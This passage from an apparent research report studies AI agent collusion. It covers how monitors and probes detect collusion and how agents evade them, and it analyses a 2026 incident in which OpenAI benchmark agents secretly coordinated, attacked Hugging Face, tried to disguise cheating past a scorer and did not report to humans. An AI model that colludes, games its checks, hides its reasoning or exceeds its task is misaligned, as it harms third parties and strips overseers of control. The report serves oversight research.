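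If the planted faults show favouritism and the messages contain a reciprocal promise, the developer has good evidence of a deal. It can strengthen that evidence by restarting from an earlier point without the promise and checking whether the favouritism disappears. If the messages contain no sign of a deal, the favouritism is still a problem, and swapping the names on the work can help find the cause. An alarm with no change in behaviour may mean that the agents made a plan they didn't carry out, or that one of them read an instruction and ignored it.

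The developer can also change the activations. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, the success rate of collusion attempts fell from 41 to 26 per cent. Erasing a random direction did not lower it. But adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so a high probe score alone doesn't show that an agent has decided to collude.

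The planted-fault test should also include a random sample of episodes without an alarm, because otherwise the developer will never find the kinds of collusion its detector misses.

### Keeping the detector out of training

Penalising agents whenever the detector raises an alarm can train them to collude in ways it misses. In the review game, suppose each alarm reduces the pair's reward by 20, and the detector flags 90 per cent of blind acceptances and 5 per cent of honest checks. Checking then earns an average of 3 − 1 = 2, and blind acceptance earns 10 − 18 = −8. But a form of blind acceptance that the detector flags only 5 per cent of the time would earn 10 − 1 = 9. If the agents find one, training will favour it. The alarm rate will then be the same for honest and colluding pairs, so the detector will no longer be useful as a test.

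Agents may become harder to monitor even without such a penalty. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents that a monitor was reading their messages and activations, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87 to 71 per cent. The share fell to 55 per cent when they also told colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the monitor's threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents had only been prompted, not trained against the monitor.

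*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then on documents about a monitor that would read its reasoning and could have it shut down. The model kept denying defects, but its reasoning became harder to follow. None of the documents contained examples of disguised reasoning. Further training reversed this effect, so developers may be able to train models to reason more openly. To check whether such training has worked, they still need a detector that was not used in it.

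Choosing between trained models by their alarm rates has a similar effect. If a developer trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, it may have picked the version that evades the detector best. The developer should choose with one detector and check the result with another, preferably one that uses a different kind of evidence.

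## Did cooperative training cause the OpenAI agents' coordination?

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Within days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

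For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't run most of the tests that could trace the behaviour to a cause, such as swapping partners or wiping memories. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

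Many of the agents had tasks that seemed impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer.

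It is unclear whether this was collusion, because the agents may not have gained anything. The harm to Hugging Face is much better documented than any benefit to them. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably before submitting an answer, and Wijk and colleagues didn't establish how the others finished.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train".

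OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the main model's training aimed to develop persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. It also describes a collaboration tool, used in training OpenAI's frontier models, that lets an agent launch a small number of others, give them parts of its task and exchange information with them.

Neither account gives the training objective. "Encouraged" could mean that every agent receives the team's score, that each is rewarded for its own part, or that the agents are prompted to cooperate. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some details of the main model's training from Wijk and colleagues' report.

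The missing detail matters because agents learn different kinds of help from different objectives. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of passing its task. It can run an experiment that ends its own attempt but raises the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent rewarded only for its own task would lose 0.1 expected passes. An agent rewarded for the group's total passes would gain 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. If it carried that habit into an evaluation where every agent had a separate task, it would still give up its own attempt to help the others.

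OpenAI believes that agents learned from the collaboration tool that working together was useful, and that training then reinforced collaboration through improvised channels. During training, agents occasionally communicated through such channels even when the tool was switched off. Often one agent had left a note as a memory aid or to test a system, and others found it and realised that they weren't alone. In May 2026, for example, an agent that needed a missing file left a message asking others to upload it.

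In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. This is the best public evidence that training contributed to the coordination, but it doesn't show that the collaboration tool started it. An agent that gets a missing answer from another agent may pass its task and earn a reward, even if it has never used the tool. OpenAI's report doesn't compare this run with one without the tool.

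The main model had also trained while an earlier improvised message board was available, so it may have learned that shared services are a good place to find other agents' notes. This is a much narrower lesson than learning to help its peers.

### A habit of helping peers

Some agents made sacrifices to help others. Several disabled programs they needed for their own tasks, to test whether easier versions would replace them. Others left scripts that would send the group information about the scorer after the agents themselves had submitted their answers and stopped running. One of these agents noted that the message board "helps others but we don't need", and set up its script anyway.

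Wijk and colleagues did not see the free-riding they might have expected, in which an agent works only on its own task while encouraging others to do work that benefits everyone. They also found very few explicit trades. Agents mostly shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return.

The agents organised themselves in a way similar to how OpenAI had trained them to use the collaboration tool. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. This fits a habit learned in training, but a capable model could also have learned to delegate from human writing.

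The sacrifices are weaker evidence than they first appear. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left, or that had already seen the flag and believed the scorer would fail them. An agent with almost no chance of passing loses almost nothing from the experiment in the earlier example, so it might agree even if it cares mostly about its own task. One agent with a large remaining budget at first worried about giving up its chance, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

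The agents' willingness to help had limits. The agent that proposed the scripts that reported on the scorer deleted its own shortly before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks.

Some agents may have been following orders. One that agreed to sacrifice its task wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Multi-agent training could also teach this, since an agent launched to do part of a task has to accept work from the agent that launched it. Teaching agents to check who has authority over them would make them less likely to obey strangers, but might do little about an agent that volunteers out of generosity.

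A developer could separate these explanations by giving agents solvable tasks and then asking them to help a peer, when helping would lower their own chance of passing by a known amount. Some agents would receive a plain description of the peer's problem, and others would receive an assignment from a self-appointed coordinator. If agents helped only when given the assignment, they would be obeying. Running the same test on a version of the model saved before multi-agent training would show whether it already tended to help or obey.

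### Help that served the agent's own task

An agent can use a message board without caring about its peers. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it used its first message to ask for ideas. Other agents had a good reason to read and post if they expected answers in return.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

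| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

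The low figure for helping peers suggests that most agents joined because they expected something useful. But a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so an agent looking for such a method could have been acting for itself, the group or both.

The figures are also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, and agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check its classifications closely, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

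Self-interest can't easily explain the scripts that ran after the agents that wrote them had stopped. It could explain much of the ordinary sharing, even without explicit trades, if agents expected to benefit from a more active board.

Giving agents a channel they can write to but not read would test whether they share discoveries because they expect help in return. The agents would be told beforehand that other agents could see their messages but that no reply would ever reach them. If they shared discoveries only when they could receive something back, they were probably pursuing their own tasks. If they shared just as much without replies, expecting help could not be the reason.

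### Copies that reason alike

Because nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same model, many could have the same idea at about the same time. The founder of the main message board didn't know that other agents had started one about five hours earlier. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently independently. Newcomers often understood terse messages that seemed to give too little context. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents shared a model and had similar tasks.

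This similarity helps explain how the agents organised themselves so quickly, but not why they were inclined to coordinate. Copies of a model could just as easily all ignore the board. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible programming tasks, copies of one model sabotaged each other.

Brown's account of earlier models also counts against this explanation. According to Understanding AI, he said that reasoning models trained to think alone lost concentration when they received messages and seemed to prefer working by themselves. Copies of those models were just as similar to each other, so similarity alone wasn't enough to make them cooperate. Brown attributes the change mainly to models becoming more general and powerful. But OpenAI was changing both its models and their training, so his account can't show which mattered more.

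GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, so the coordination wasn't confined to copies of one model. This is only weak evidence that shared habits didn't matter, because the same company trained both models and may have taught them to collaborate in similar ways.

Similarity could still affect how much agents help. An agent may help its copies because it expects them to make the same choice and help too. A developer could test this by mixing in models from other companies and telling only some of the agents who their peers are. It should also have another model rewrite the messages so that agents can't recognise a copy by its style. If agents helped only those they believed to be copies, that would suggest the belief affects their choice, while equal help for everyone would make a general habit of helping more likely.

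### Rewards for passing tasks that seemed impossible

The evidence is strongest that impossible tasks drove agents to the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw is unusable in 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

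(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This makes it harder to measure how impossible tasks affect board use, because an agent that can't solve its task keeps working and has more time to find the board.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. Some training tasks were broken, and agents could earn a reward by getting round the problem in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained control of the machine and changed the time that way. Over one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, agents probed systems outside the task more and more often.

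A model trained on its own could learn that there is often a hidden way to complete a task that looks impossible, and that finding it earns a reward. If the model then found a board full of suggestions, it would have good reason to use them. That explains why agents looked for help and persisted, but not why they helped others after their own attempts were over.

A test could give agents solvable tasks that take as long as the impossible ones, with a message board in plain view. If the agents ignored the board, the impossible tasks were probably necessary for the coordination. If they still answered strangers' questions, even when this hurt their own results, they had a reason to help other than the impossible tasks. The developer could also train a version of the model without rewarding it for passing broken tasks, and see whether it still searched for a board.

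These explanations are compatible. Impossible tasks probably sent agents looking for shortcuts, and they kept using the board because it was useful. Their similarity made it easier to agree on conventions. A learned habit of cooperating could plausibly explain why agents gave help that didn't benefit them, but that help is the hardest evidence to interpret because so many of the agents that made sacrifices thought they had already failed.

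The setting mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI gives its customers, so training had evidently not made the attacks inevitable. But the test did not measure how much agents helped each other, and the habit of cooperating may not have weakened as much.

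### Agents that kept quiet and agents that reported

Many of the OpenAI agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered telling a human about this or other misconduct, and none that tried to. Some said that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked for permission on the board, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

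The board could therefore restrain its members, but it also became a substitute for human authority. As with Zarov and colleagues' teams, a shared reward is only one possible reason the agents didn't report to people, so we can't tell from their silence which objective OpenAI used.

In Google DeepMind's September 2026 study of 100 agents proving theorems, an exploit also spread among the agents, but some of them reported it. An open channel can evidently carry warnings as well as exploits. We can't attribute the difference in reporting between these agents and OpenAI's to the training objective, because the two groups also had different models, tasks and instructions. Neither case compares agents that differ only in what training rewarded them for.

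### Isolating the training objective

To find out whether a cooperative objective causes this kind of coordination, a developer would have to train several versions of a model from the same starting point, with the same tasks and the same amount of training.

| Version | Other agents during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | None | Own task |
| Separate rewards | Present, with a messaging tool | Own task |
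| Shared reward | Present, with a messaging tool | The group's total |

The developer would then give all three versions separate tasks and an unsanctioned message board in a sealed test environment. Comparing the solo and separate-rewards versions would show the effect of training among other agents, while comparing the separate-rewards and shared-reward versions would show the effect of sharing a reward. If the shared-reward version helped strangers no more than the separate-rewards version did, the shared reward would be an unlikely cause, even if both helped more than the solo version.

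In the July incident, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Because they were reading the same messages and responding to each other, this is closer to one observation of a group than to 533 separate decisions, so the evidence is weaker than the number of agents suggests. A different early message might have led most of them to do something else.

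The experiment would therefore need many small groups that can't contact each other. Suppose helping others to one's own disadvantage becomes common in 14 of 20 groups with the shared-reward model and in 6 of 20 with the separate-rewards model. That is a difference of 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 68 points. It would be good evidence that the two trained models differ, but one of them might have developed an unusual habit by chance during training. The developer would have to repeat the training several times to attribute the difference to the training objective.

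OpenAI could start with a less expensive test using saved versions of the research model and its relatives, which it has kept in restricted storage. If these include versions from before and after the multi-agent training, OpenAI could run them on the same tasks to see when the habit of helping appeared. Other parts of the training will also have changed between those versions, so the test would narrow down the possible causes but not identify a single one. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to investigate how training produced the motives behind serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. For this incident, those researchers would need access to the saved models and the reward OpenAI used.
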